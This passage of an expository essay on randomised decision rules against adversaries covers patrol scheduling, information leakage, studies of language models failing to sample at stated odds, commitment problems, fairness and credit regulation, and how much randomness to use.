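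Xu and colleagues proved that some leakage of this kind is inevitable when the defender always uses all its patrols. A robot at one store can't be at another, so seeing any place whose protection is uncertain tells an observer something about the rest. Their remedy is to calculate the best odds for each place as if nothing leaked, and then choose the mixture of schedules with the highest entropy that keeps those odds. If $p_S$ is the probability of schedule $S$ and $x_i$ the required odds for place $i$, the program is

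$$\max_p \; -\sum_S p_S \log p_S \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{S \ni i} p_S = x_i \;\text{ for every } i,$$

with the $p_S$ non-negative and adding up to 1. Entropy is more useful here than it was for the two stores. Because the constraint fixes the odds for each place, the defender loses nothing against an adversary who sees only those odds.

The main difficulty is computation. Standard security software mixes only a few schedules because that is faster, but doing so makes leakage worse. Finding the mixture with the highest entropy is intractable in general, but Xu and colleagues give fast methods for small numbers of patrols and for air marshals on round trips.

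In random games with 20 targets and six patrols, a method that calculates the best defence for a specific leak did better than maximum entropy when the defender knew exactly which target the attacker was watching. It did worse when the defender's beliefs were inaccurate, or when an attacker had misled the defender about which target was leaking. These were simulations, but the result makes sense because a defence built around one leak moves patrols towards the target thought to be leaking and away from the others.

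### Measuring the adversary's access

A few measurements would settle most of these choices. Suppose the thief sees where the robot is standing on a share $s$ of nights. The three-to-one mixture loses 1.5 on those nights and 0.75 on the others, while always guarding A loses 1 every night if the thief knows the rule. The mixture is better when

$$0.75(1-s) + 1.5s < 1, \quad\text{or}\quad s < \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

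No other odds beat the better of these two rules, so the owner only needs to know whether the thief sees the robot on more than a third of nights.

| What to measure | What it decides |
|---|---|
| How often the adversary learns the draw before acting | Whether to randomise |
| Whether the party that picks the case also responds to the rule | Whether to reveal the draw to the person being judged |
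| How many tries it gets, and what each one costs | How low the chance of success per try has to be |
| How cheaply it can vary a case | Whether to fix the draw for each case |
| Which places it can watch | How much to vary the schedules |

An adversary's number of tries is easy to underestimate, because a system's records usually show tries per account. If one adversary controls 20 accounts and tries once from each, the records look as if 20 different people tried once. The price of a new account is a better guide, because it determines how many tries an adversary can afford.

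## Whether a system can randomise and keep to its odds

Even if the thief can't see the robot and gets only one try a night, the three-to-one mixture protects the stores only if the robot draws at random and the owner accepts the result. Both conditions can fail, because people and language models are poor at choosing at random, and a decision-maker whose odds have worked can often gain by dropping them.

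### How much randomness a repeated game needs

In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin every round breaks even on average against any opponent. Suppose instead that the player tosses a coin ten times at the start, uses the results to pick one of 1,024 prepared sequences of moves, and follows that sequence for 100 rounds. Each round, an opponent who knows the list can predict the move made by most of the sequences that fit the play so far. Every wrong prediction rules out at least half of those sequences, so the opponent is wrong at most ten times and wins at least 90 rounds.

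Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, prove in general that if a two-player zero-sum game requires randomness, the amount each player needs for an equilibrium grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If a player's odds are wrong in any round, the opponent can gain by exploiting them once and then playing the minimax mixture for the rest of the game, which guarantees at least the usual payoff. Every round therefore needs its full share of entropy. For the two stores that is 0.81 bits a night, or about 296 bits a year.

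The result doesn't hold for every game. A fixed amount of randomness can be enough for any number of rounds if, for each player, the game has an equilibrium in which that player does better than the worst the others could force on them. The players can then follow a mostly predictable plan and punish anyone who departs from it. This exception doesn't cover a thief and a store owner, because they have no shared interest in keeping to such a plan.

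A computer can meet the requirement with only a short random seed. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches the seed into a long sequence that no opponent with realistic computing power can tell from coin tosses. Such generators exist only if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Hubáček and colleagues show that if no such functions exist, an opponent with ordinary computing power can profit from any player who is short of randomness. In practice, a conventional program with a good generator and a secret seed can follow its owner's odds for years.

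### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

People don't have a random number generator in their heads. A person can choose each action with the right frequency and still be predictable, because the order of the choices matters too. A robot that guards A for three nights and then B for one, in a repeating cycle, is at A three-quarters of the time. A thief who has worked out the cycle steals from B, worth 1, on the three nights the robot is at A, and from A, worth 3, on the fourth. He averages 1.5 a night, as much as he would if he could see where the robot was.

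*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) summarises earlier evidence on people. In laboratory games, the average over all players is often close to the equilibrium odds, but individual players depart from them. Professional athletes, who play for high stakes and have long practice, come closer.

The best-known field study is Mark Walker and John Wooders's *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001). A tennis player who mixes serves correctly should win equally often on serves to the left and to the right, since otherwise he would gain by using the better side more. Walker and Wooders found that win rates fit this prediction, but the players switched sides too often for their choices to be independent. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta's *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003) found both equal success rates and independent choices in football penalties. But a penalty taker may go weeks between kicks, which probably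 makes it easier not to react to the last one. Wooders, Romain Gauriot and Lionel Page later studied nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to the theory, women's were somewhat less so, and higher-ranked players fitted it better.

Equal win rates are weaker evidence of randomising than they look, because the robot's four-night cycle would also produce them against a thief who hadn't noticed the pattern. A receiver who knows that a server switches sides 60 per cent of the time can guess right 60 per cent of the time, even if the serves are split evenly between the two sides.

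People can also use outside aids to randomise. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) describes a player in a horse-racing game who began choosing with prime numbers, and the results then evened out. This method stops working once the opponent learns it.

### Language models asked to follow stated odds

A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The probabilities it gives to words needn't match the odds that a user asks for, so drawing words at random doesn't guarantee that the model will randomise as asked.

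Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the stated probability was 49 per cent, the answer was almost always "0". All eight models switched from "0" to "1" when the stated probability passed one half. Raising one model's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, to its maximum made almost no difference. The models they tested on a version of matching pennies could work out the right mixture of moves but didn't play it.

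In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked each of 11 models for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions. When each draw came from a separate request, ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. When a model produced all 1,000 draws in one response, the best model passed on six distributions and the median model passed on one. Within a single response, a model can adjust later draws to correct for earlier ones, but this dependence can also make the draws predictable.

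Models can usually state the odds correctly even when they fail to follow them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose between A and B with odds of 70 to 30, and it chose A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave the right odds. Training models to follow instructions seems to worsen this problem. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, one small model's average error rose from 0.20 before this training to 0.54 after it. A version given extra training on code instead had an average error of 0.17.

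An adversary can exploit a system that fails to keep to its odds. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told three of Google's Gemini models to guard one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. Had they done so, an attacker would have succeeded 75 per cent of the time. The models guarded one server so rarely that an attacker who knew how often they chose each server would succeed between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time.

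Showing a model its earlier choices brings its frequencies closer to the requested odds but creates patterns in the sequence. Foster asked six models to make ten choices in a row at even odds, with a record of their earlier choices. Five of them came close to an even split, but they switched actions from one choice to the next 80 to 99 per cent of the time. All 48 of one model's sequences contained exactly five of each action, whereas fair coin tosses would produce that split in about 12 of 48. These models switched too often, as the tennis players did, but to a much greater degree, and an opponent who always bet on a switch would beat them easily.

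### Whether a random-number tool cures the fault

A tool that supplies random numbers largely solves the problem of following stated odds. Converting a random number into a choice is ordinary arithmetic. Gu and colleagues found that all but the smallest models they tried could do it for simple distributions. For example, to pick one of seven colours, a model can divide the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, one per colour, and choose the colour whose part contains the number.

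The source of the random number also needs checking. When Gu and colleagues let models write and run their own code, the code looked correct but the choices were badly skewed, probably because the environment started every run from the same seed. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped those that followed the instruction. But a clock is a weak source against an adversary. If the clock counts microseconds and the adversary knows to the second when the program started, he has only a million seeds to try, and about 20 coin-toss results would usually identify the right one.

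A tool doesn't ensure that the model will choose good odds, or use the tool at all. Foster tested this with a variant of matching pennies in which one player, Row, wants to match the other, Column. Row wins $k$ times the base prize for matching on one action, called Top, and twice the base prize for matching on the other. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time however large $k$ is, because Row's odds have to make Column indifferent and Column's prizes don't change. Column should adjust instead, by playing Top only $1/k$ of the time.

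When $k$ was 8 and the models had no tool, they played Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies as Row. In an earlier experiment, 96 per cent of human subjects did the same. A Column player who expected Row to play Top 95 per cent of the time could earn 30 per cent more than in equilibrium. In many of the replies that Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium mixture and then made a case for a single action. In one, it wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then added, "But since I have to pick one".

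The table gives the results with and without the tool. The error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the odds Foster told the model to follow and how often it made each choice. The fourth column shows how often the model requested a random number when the game's prizes were unequal.

| Model | Error without tool | Error with tool | Use of the tool in the game | Could an opponent still profit? |
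|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | Nearly always | No clear gain |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | No clear gain |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (at $k = 8$) | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | Yes |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | Yes |

With the tool, the errors are about as small as perfect randomising would give in samples of this size. But an opponent could earn roughly 4 to 14 per cent more than in equilibrium against four of the six models. Gemma 4 hardly ever used the tool in the game, while Nemotron used it nearly every time but often with the wrong odds. The opponents in these calculations knew the models' past choices but didn't adapt during play, so a real adversary might do better.

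A designer who already knows the right odds can avoid these failures by having ordinary software make the draw and carry out the action. The model can still help estimate the payoffs.

### Why a successful rule tempts its owner

A system that can randomise may still decide not to. In the two-feature example, the Jury prevented faking and reached 75 per cent accuracy by promising to accept every 2 and half of the 1s. But once everyone has shown their true feature, the Jury can see who is qualified, so it would be right every time if it broke its promise and rejected every 1.

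The gain doesn't last, because the next group of applicants will expect the Jury to reject every 1. They will all fake, and accuracy will fall to 50 per cent.

Braverman and Garg prove that, under the same assumptions about costs as before, the Jury has a reason to abandon any randomised rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule after people have responded to it.

The proof starts from a Jury that has no such reason. Let $\pi(x)$ be the share of people whose true feature is $x$, $h(x)$ the probability that they are qualified, and $\Delta(x)$ the feature they show in response to the rule. Among people who show feature $y$, the number of qualified people minus the number of unqualified people is proportional to

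$$\sum_{x:\,\Delta(x)=y} \pi(x)\,\big(2h(x)-1\big).$$

The Jury does best by accepting everyone who shows $y$ if this sum is positive, and by rejecting them all if it is negative. A Jury with no temptation can therefore use intermediate odds only where the sum is zero. At those features it is right half the time whatever it does, so randomising gains it nothing.

If a fixed rule replaces the old one and accepts only the features that the old one accepted with certainty, some people who used to face a random draw will change their features to be accepted. This takes no more effort for people who start higher, so those who move come from the top of the group. They are at least as likely to be qualified as not, so accepting them can't reduce accuracy. The fixed rule is therefore at least as accurate as the randomised one, so a randomised rule can beat every fixed rule only if the Jury is tempted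 to break it.

If the original thief uses his own best odds, the store owner gains nothing by overriding the draw, because he loses the same amount on average wherever the robot stands. He is tempted to override it when the thief's gains differ from the owner's losses, which is why commitment is valuable in those security games.

Competition strengthens the Jury's temptation to drop its odds. Braverman and Garg point out that one college among many has little effect on whether applicants fake, so it can drop its odds and gain accuracy while most of the resulting harm falls on the other colleges. They also note that the law may require a college to treat identical applicants identically, which would rule out random odds.

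### Binding the decision-maker

One remedy is to penalise the decision-maker for breaking its promise, through a contract, a regulator or damage to its reputation. Suppose the college in the two-feature example admits students every year, and applicants stop trusting its odds once it breaks them. If it breaks them in the first year, it gains 25 percentage points of accuracy that year but loses 25 in each later year, so by the third year it is worse off overall than if it had kept its word. The penalty to its reputation works only if applicants find out that the college broke its odds.

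Verifiable draws help a system keep to its odds. For example, a college that admits applicants by random draw could publish its odds at the application deadline, along with a numbered list of applications and the features it will use. It could then calculate each draw from the application number and a public random number that nobody controls, such as the result of the next day's national lottery. Anyone could repeat the calculation. The college has to publish the list before the lottery, because if it could renumber the applications afterwards, it could choose who got in.

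A store owner also needs secrecy, because the thief can read the lottery result. Each evening, before the lottery, the owner could choose a random key and publish its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that is easy to compute from the key but impractical to reverse. The robot's position would depend on both the key and the lottery number. The next morning the owner would reveal the key, and anyone could check that it matched the fingerprint and that the robot had followed the draw. The key would have to be long enough that the thief couldn't find it by trying every possibility.

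Neither scheme stops a decision-maker from ignoring the draw. They only make the breach visible, so somebody must still be able to punish it.

### Putting the randomness into the data

Braverman and Garg prefer to remove the temptation by letting the Jury see only a noisy version of each person's feature, to which it applies a fixed rule. In their example, people with a 2 always show a 2, while people with a 1 show a 1 or a 2 with equal probability. The Jury accepts everyone who shows a 2 and no one else.

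An unqualified person who does nothing now has a 0.5 chance of getting in. She could raise that to 1 by paying 0.5 to become, in effect, a person with a 2, but the gain would only equal the cost, so she doesn't bother. The Jury is right about everyone who is qualified and half of the others, which makes it right 75 per cent of the time, the same as under the randomised rule.

But this time the Jury has no reason to change its rule. Everyone who shows a 1 is unqualified, and two-thirds of those who show a 2 are qualified, so the fixed rule is also the best use of the data. The same method works for other costs. If faking costs $c$, a person with a 1 needs to show a 2 with probability $1-c$, and the Jury's accuracy is $(1+c)/2$, the same as with the best randomised rule.

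The Jury must not be able to remove the noise. Suppose it adds a second test with independent noise of the same kind. Someone who shows a 1 on either test must be unqualified, so the Jury will want to accept only people who show a 2 on both. An unqualified person who doesn't fake then gets in a quarter of the time. Faking raises her chance by 0.75 at a cost of 0.5, so every unqualified person fakes, and the second test lowers the Jury's accuracy to 50 per cent.

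Braverman and Garg argue that limiting the information a decision-maker receives is easier than making it ignore information it already has. For instance, a regulator could forbid colleges from asking for more than one test score. This is a good argument when someone else controls the data. But a college that runs its own tests can always run another, so keeping its information noisy takes as much commitment as keeping to random odds. The right amount of noise may also be hard to arrange, and it changes how mistakes fall on different groups of people, which the next section discusses.

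### Testing a particular system

Testing the robot's frequencies requires many draws. If it guards A on 75 of 100 trial nights, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is 8.5 percentage points. Its true probability of guarding A could be as low as 66.5 per cent, which would let the thief take about 1 a night, as much as if the robot always guarded A. With 1,000 trials, the margin falls to 2.7 points, and the thief could take at most about 0.83 a night. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that some of the models' errors became visible only in large samples.

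The tester should also analyse each wording of the request separately. When the two actions in Foster's game had equal prizes, Gemma 4 chose whichever was listed first in all 1,440 replies as Row. It chose each action exactly 50 per cent of the time overall only because Foster had varied the order. An adversary who knew the order could have predicted every choice.

To test whether a system's choices are independent of each other, one can train a program to predict each choice from the earlier ones, then score it on choices it hasn't seen. The result is most useful when expressed as the money an opponent could make from the predictions. Foster did a similar calculation, using half of a model's replies to pick the opponent's best action and the other half to measure the profit, but ignored the order of the replies.

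A test of whether a decision-maker keeps to its odds should look at cases where it would prefer not to. If a college has promised to accept half of the applicants with a 1, and 1,000 of them apply, it should accept between about 470 and 530. But it could still cheat by choosing the 500 whose other records it likes best. Applicants with weak records would then have no chance with a 1 and good reason to fake. So the tester should also check that nothing else in the applications predicts which of these applicants were accepted.

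Anyone who has the seed of a good random number generator can predict its whole sequence, even though the sequence looks random to everyone else. Statistical tests therefore cannot detect a stolen seed, so an audit also has to establish where the seed comes from and who can read it.

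## What randomness costs people who are not adversaries

Even a system that randomizes fairly and follows its set probabilities makes mistakes, and many of them affect people who never tried to manipulate it. The designer can often choose who those people are.

### Choosing who bears the errors

In the two-feature example, only people with a 2 are qualified. Any rule that accepts 2s exactly 50 percentage points more often than 1s deters faking and correctly classifies 75 per cent of applicants.

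| Chance for a 1 | Chance for a 2 | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Share of all applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | None | Half | 75% |
| 25% | 75% | A quarter | A quarter | 50% |
| 0% | 50% | Half | None | 25% |

A college with places for exactly half its applicants has to use the middle rule. A lender with plenty of money can use any of the three. If it loses more on a bad loan than it would earn on a good one, the last rule costs it least, but that rule denies loans to half of all good borrowers. All three rules have the same overall accuracy, so a comparison needs to show the two kinds of error separately.

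Honest applicants can do better under a random rule than under a fixed one. On the 100-point test, an applicant with a true score of 50 had to spend two-thirds of the value of a place to reach the fixed cutoff of 52, so her net gain was only a third of that value. The random rule gives her a two-in-three chance of a place without spending anything, so her average gain is twice as large. But one time in three the college turns her away, although she is qualified and did nothing wrong, and she may reasonably ask why.

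### Like cases and reasons for refusal

Under a random rule, two people can send in identical applications and get different answers, which many people think is unfair. The rule can be defended on the grounds that both applicants had the same chance, but that defence only satisfies people who think equal treatment means equal odds rather than equal results.

A fixed cutoff has a similar problem, since it accepts everyone who scores 52 and rejects everyone who scores 51. Braverman and Garg point out that a test score depends partly on factors such as how well the applicant slept, so luck may decide who clears the cutoff. Under the random rule, one point changes an applicant's chance of acceptance by no more than a third.

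The complaint that random decisions don't give people a useful reason is harder to answer. A reason can help a refused person correct an error in her file, improve her next application or show that the decision was discriminatory. Telling her that she lost a draw does little to help with any of these, although discrimination is harder to hide when outsiders can verify the draw.

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants their reasons. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and that the lender can't leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But it can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the regulation,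 as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. These duties seem to have survived a major revision in April 2026. None of the three key changes listed in Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the duty to give reasons.

The interpretation doesn't mention random draws, so we can only infer whether it allows them. Suppose a lender refuses someone with a 2 because of an unlucky draw. It can't cite her income, because other people with the same income got loans. The draw was the real reason, so the lender would have to disclose it. The CFPB requires lenders to give the actual reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness, which suggests that a draw might be acceptable. But a draw isn't a fact about the applicant, and she would learn even less from it than from being told that she missed the qualifying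 score, which the regulation rejects as a reason.

A lender that accepts every applicant with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1 is probably safer. Everyone it refuses has a 1, so it can truthfully give that as a reason alongside the draw. In a similar case, where an application's score falls in a "gray band" and the lender refuses it after a further assessment, the interpretation requires the lender to give reasons from both stages. The duty to give reasons therefore favours rules that err by accepting unqualified people over rules that err by rejecting qualified ones.

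In other areas, the law leaves more room for random selection. US federal law puts no general duty on private employers to explain a rejection, though they can't use a draw to cover for discrimination. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind significant decisions that are fully automated. Publishing the odds could meet that requirement. In many cases people can also ask for a human to review the decision. This fits less well with a draw, because the review adds nothing if the reviewer upholds every result, and it gives the applicant a second try if the reviewer reconsiders the case.

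Braverman and Garg don't name a law that would stop a college from randomising its decisions. Geary and Gouk, whose work the bank NatWest Group funded, suggest that regulations limiting randomised classifiers may need rethinking, but they don't say which regulations.

### The case for drawing lots

Some philosophers think that fairness can require chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on John Broome's idea of a claim, which is something a person is owed in fairness because of need, merit or desert. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a doctor who chooses one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. He also argues that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim must deserve some chance,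 so he recommends lotteries in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. In Jain and colleagues' version of his example, one patient has a 99 per cent chance of surviving with the kidney and the other has a 1 per cent chance. A lottery weighted in proportion to these chances would give the second patient the kidney one time in a hundred.

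Jain and colleagues respond by drawing lots only among people near the cutoff. With 100 places, for example, the 50 strongest candidates could get places outright, and the next 100 could draw for the other 50. They tested this on Swiss records from 2003, using a hypothetical programme that could help a quarter of unemployed people and was meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predicted risk was correct about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for choosing at random. The partial lottery lowered the 63 per cent figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

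Another version uses disagreement between models to decide who enters the draw. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different samples of the data. A person whom every model placed in the top quarter was guaranteed help, and the rest entered a draw with odds based on how many models had chosen them. For one type of model, the draw allocated 32 per cent of the places and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Drawing for the same number of places near the cutoff lowered it by 0.6 points.

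These losses are small partly because the predictions were weak. If a model can barely distinguish two people, choosing between them by lot loses little, but the loss would be larger with a better model. The experiment also did not test manipulation, because nobody in the records was responding to the rule.

The argument from claims applies only to scarce goods. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, where a court has to judge each defendant separately instead of comparing them. The argument often doesn't fit ordinary lending either, because a bank that could lend to every qualified borrower doesn't satisfy anyone else's claim by refusing some of them at random.

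### Being refused everywhere

A fixed rule can do more harm when many decision-makers share it. Jain and colleagues cite a report that over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use automated hiring tools from the same supplier, HireVue. If several employers rank applicants with the same model, they may all refuse to interview someone it misjudges. If five employers instead each gave her an independent 50 per cent chance of an interview, all five would refuse her only about 3 per cent of the time.

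In simulations by Jain and colleagues, each decision-maker had places for a quarter of the candidates. With more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that reduced the expected quality of their choices by about 2 per cent meant that over 20 per cent fewer candidates were refused by everyone. Human recruiters also disagree, but Jain and colleagues don't accept this as a substitute for a lottery, because shared prejudices can lead recruiters to refuse the same people.

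Independent draws help unqualified people as well. If five colleges each accept half of the 1s, a person with a 1 who applies to all five has a 97 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Braverman and Garg note that the right odds depend on the number of colleges, so the colleges would have to coordinate. If everyone applied to all five at once, each college would have to accept only 13 per cent of the 1s to keep the overall chance at one half.

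If a system ties each person's random draw to a verified identity so that no one can retry for a better one, an honest person who gets a bad draw is refused every time she applies. Decision-makers who do this should each use a different secret key, so that a bad draw with one doesn't carry over to the others.

### Noise and groups with unequal costs

A single fixed cutoff tends to misjudge the smaller of two groups with different manipulation costs, but Braverman and Garg show that adding noise to the scores can make the rule equally accurate for both. In their model, the groups are identical in their qualifications and differ only in what manipulation costs them. Each person has a true score, and the college sees that score plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. One extra point then raises the chance of clearing a cutoff by at most

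$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma} \approx \frac{0.4}{\sigma}.$$

If a point costs the group with lower costs a tenth of what a place is worth, a standard deviation of 4 points is enough to stop anyone from buying points. The difference in costs then no longer affects behaviour, so the rule is equally accurate for both groups.

The table applies their formulas to true scores with a standard deviation of 9 points. A figure of 100 per cent means the college does as well as it would if it saw true scores and nobody gamed them, and zero means it does no better than it would by rejecting everyone.

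| Cost of a point in each group | One cutoff, equal groups | One cutoff, tiny minority | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 1 | 88% for both | 100% for the majority, 61% for the minority | 91% for both |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 96% for both | 100% for the majority, 86% for the minority | 91% for both |

In both rows, noise helps a small minority at the majority's expense. It raises overall accuracy only when the groups are similar in size and their costs are very different. Braverman and Garg prove this with a single example, the equal groups in the first row, where the gain is tiny. Their proof assumes that scores are only weakly related to qualifications. If each point raised the chance of being qualified by half a percentage point, noise would improve accuracy from about 53.2 to 53.3 per cent.

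The college has to add enough noise to deter the people who can manipulate most cheaply, and that noise applies to everyone, including people who could never afford to raise their score by a point. Separate cutoffs for the two groups would be fully accurate in this model, but Braverman and Garg point out that a decision-maker may not be allowed to use a protected characteristic.

US lenders now have less legal reason to worry about a cutoff that misjudges a minority. The April 2026 revision of Regulation B removed the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could count as discriminatory because of its results. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that the revision took effect on July 21 and that it is unclear whether courts will agree with it.

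### Which disagreements evidence can settle

An auditor could test whether a shared rule shuts out the same people everywhere by running four lenders' models on the files of people known to be creditworthy. If each lender independently refused 30 per cent of them, fewer than 1 per cent would be refused by all four. A much higher figure would show that the lenders were making the same mistakes. Past data can also show how much accuracy a partial lottery would lose, and field experiments like the one in Kenya can measure how the effort and expense of manipulation differ between groups.

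Broome and Hooker could agree on every patient's chance of survival and still disagree about whether the weaker candidate should be in the draw. Data also can't determine whether equal odds count as equal treatment, or how many unqualified applicants a college should accept to avoid rejecting a qualified one. A lender can calculate how much money it loses from each kind of error, but that calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to the borrower.

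The CFPB could add a paragraph to its interpretation to answer the legal question of whether losing a random draw is an adequate reason for refusing credit.

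## How to choose the level of uncertainty

A system that randomises makes slightly worse decisions all the time, including when no adversary is around. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how often adversaries appear. The fraction of occasions on which one is present is the hostile share, $q$. For a rule $x$, let $D(x)$ be the decision quality it gives up compared with the best rule for a world without adversaries, and let $L(x)$ be its exploitation loss when an adversary responds to it. The designer should choose the rule that minimises

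$$D(x) + q\,L(x).$$

Without adversaries, only the first term matters, and the best rule needs no randomness. If every rule did the routine work equally well, only the second term would matter, and the designer would make the adversary's options equally attractive, as the store owner did with odds of three to one. Most systems fall between these cases.

### Adding randomness until it stops paying

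In the guessing game that Villacorta and Pelta studied, a system picks at random among its $k$ best actions, each worth $\alpha$ less than the one before, and earns nothing when the adversary guesses right. Their formulas cover an adversary who is always present and one who never is. If the adversary is present in a share $q$ of rounds, the average payoff is

$$\Big(1-\frac{q}{k}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{\alpha(k-1)}{2}\Big).$$

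Each extra action lowers decision quality by $\alpha/2$. It also makes a correct guess less likely, which lowers the exploitation loss by about $(1+\alpha/2)/k^2$. The system should keep adding actions until the quality it loses equals the exploitation it avoids, weighted by the hostile share:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2} = q\,\frac{1+\alpha/2}{k^2}, \quad\text{or}\quad k = \sqrt{\frac{q(2+\alpha)}{\alpha}} .$$

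The table uses $\alpha = 0.05$ and rounds $k$ to the better whole number.

| Hostile share | Best number of actions | Average payoff | Payoff if the system always uses six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

A system that prepares for constant attack does almost as well as possible when attacks come half the time, but considerably worse than it could when they are rare. When attacks come less than about 5 per cent of the time, a system should always take its best action and accept that the adversary will sometimes guess it.

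### Why the answer is often a corner

The two stores don't give such a gradual answer. Suppose the robot also restocks shelves at the store it guards, and this work is worth 0.4 a night at A and nothing at B. The thief comes on a fraction $q$ of nights and knows the odds. If the robot guards A with probability $p$, the owner's average value per night is

$$0.4p - q\max\{3(1-p),\; p\}.$$

When $p$ is below 3/4, the thief robs A. Raising $p$ then stocks more shelves and reduces theft, so the owner should never go below 3/4. When $p$ is above 3/4, the thief robs B. Raising $p$ by a small amount then adds 0.4 times that amount in routine work and increases theft losses by $q$ times that amount. The owner should therefore set $p$ to 3/4 if $q$ is above 0.4 and to 1 if $q$ is below 0.4.

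| Robot's rule | Value when $q = 0.3$ | Value when $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Guard A with probability 3/4 | 0.075 | −0.075 |
| Fair coin | −0.25 | −0.55 |

No probability between 3/4 and 1 is better than both endpoints. The value is made of straight lines, so it is highest at an end or at the kink where the thief changes stores, which is called a corner solution. If the stores are worth $a$ and $b$, with $a > b$, and routine work is worth $v$ more at the first store, the kink is at $a/(a+b)$ and the owner should randomise only if $q$ is above $v/b$.

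The kink exists because this thief switches stores abruptly. A thief who chooses the better target only most of the time, like the one in the earlier quantal-response example with $\lambda = 1$, changes his behaviour gradually. Against him, the owner should always guard A if attacks come on fewer than about 56 per cent of nights. Above that rate, the best probability of guarding A falls slowly, to 0.97 when attacks come on 75 per cent of nights and 0.94 when they come every night.

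### What a quality floor leaves open

An owner who maximises entropy subject to a floor on routine reward doesn't use $q$ or the value of the goods. The robot earns at most 0.4 a night from restocking, so with a floor of 75 per cent it must earn at least 0.3, which requires $p \ge 0.75$.

| Floor on routine reward | Probability of guarding A | Entropy in bits | Value when $q = 0.3$ | Value when $q = 0.5$ |
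|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.075 | −0.075 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.97 | −0.12 | −0.36 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.55 |

A floor of 75 per cent produces the best mixture for an owner who faces attacks on half of all nights. A floor of 50 per cent produces the fair coin, which is far worse than no randomness. Paruchuri and colleagues treat the floor as an input that might come from a drone's mission specification, and suggest trying several floors to see how reward and entropy trade off. That comparison wouldn't show the owner that the exploitation loss doubles as the floor drops from 75 to 50 per cent.

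Another weakness of percentage floors is that what they permit can change even when the owner's best choice does not. Suppose restocking is worth 1 at A and 0.6 at B. The difference is still 0.4, so the owner's best choice is the same as before. But a coin toss now earns an average of 80 per cent of the highest routine reward, so a floor of 75 per cent permits it.

### Capping a reviewer's chance of getting a paper

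In peer review, organisers can set the amount of chance directly. At large computer science conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review. Software combines each bid with a measure of how closely the reviewer's work matches the paper to produce a similarity score, then picks the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer who understands this can bid for a friend's paper to praise it, or for a rival's to get it rejected.

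Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, put a ceiling on the probability of every pairing. Let $S_{rp}$ be the similarity between reviewer $r$ and paper $p$, $F_{rp}$ the probability that the reviewer gets the paper, and $Q_{rp}$ the ceiling. If each paper needs $\ell$ reviewers and nobody reviews more than $k$ papers, the program is

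$$\max_F \sum_{r,p} S_{rp}F_{rp} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r F_{rp} = \ell, \quad \sum_p F_{rp} \le k, \quad 0 \le F_{rp} \le Q_{rp}.$$

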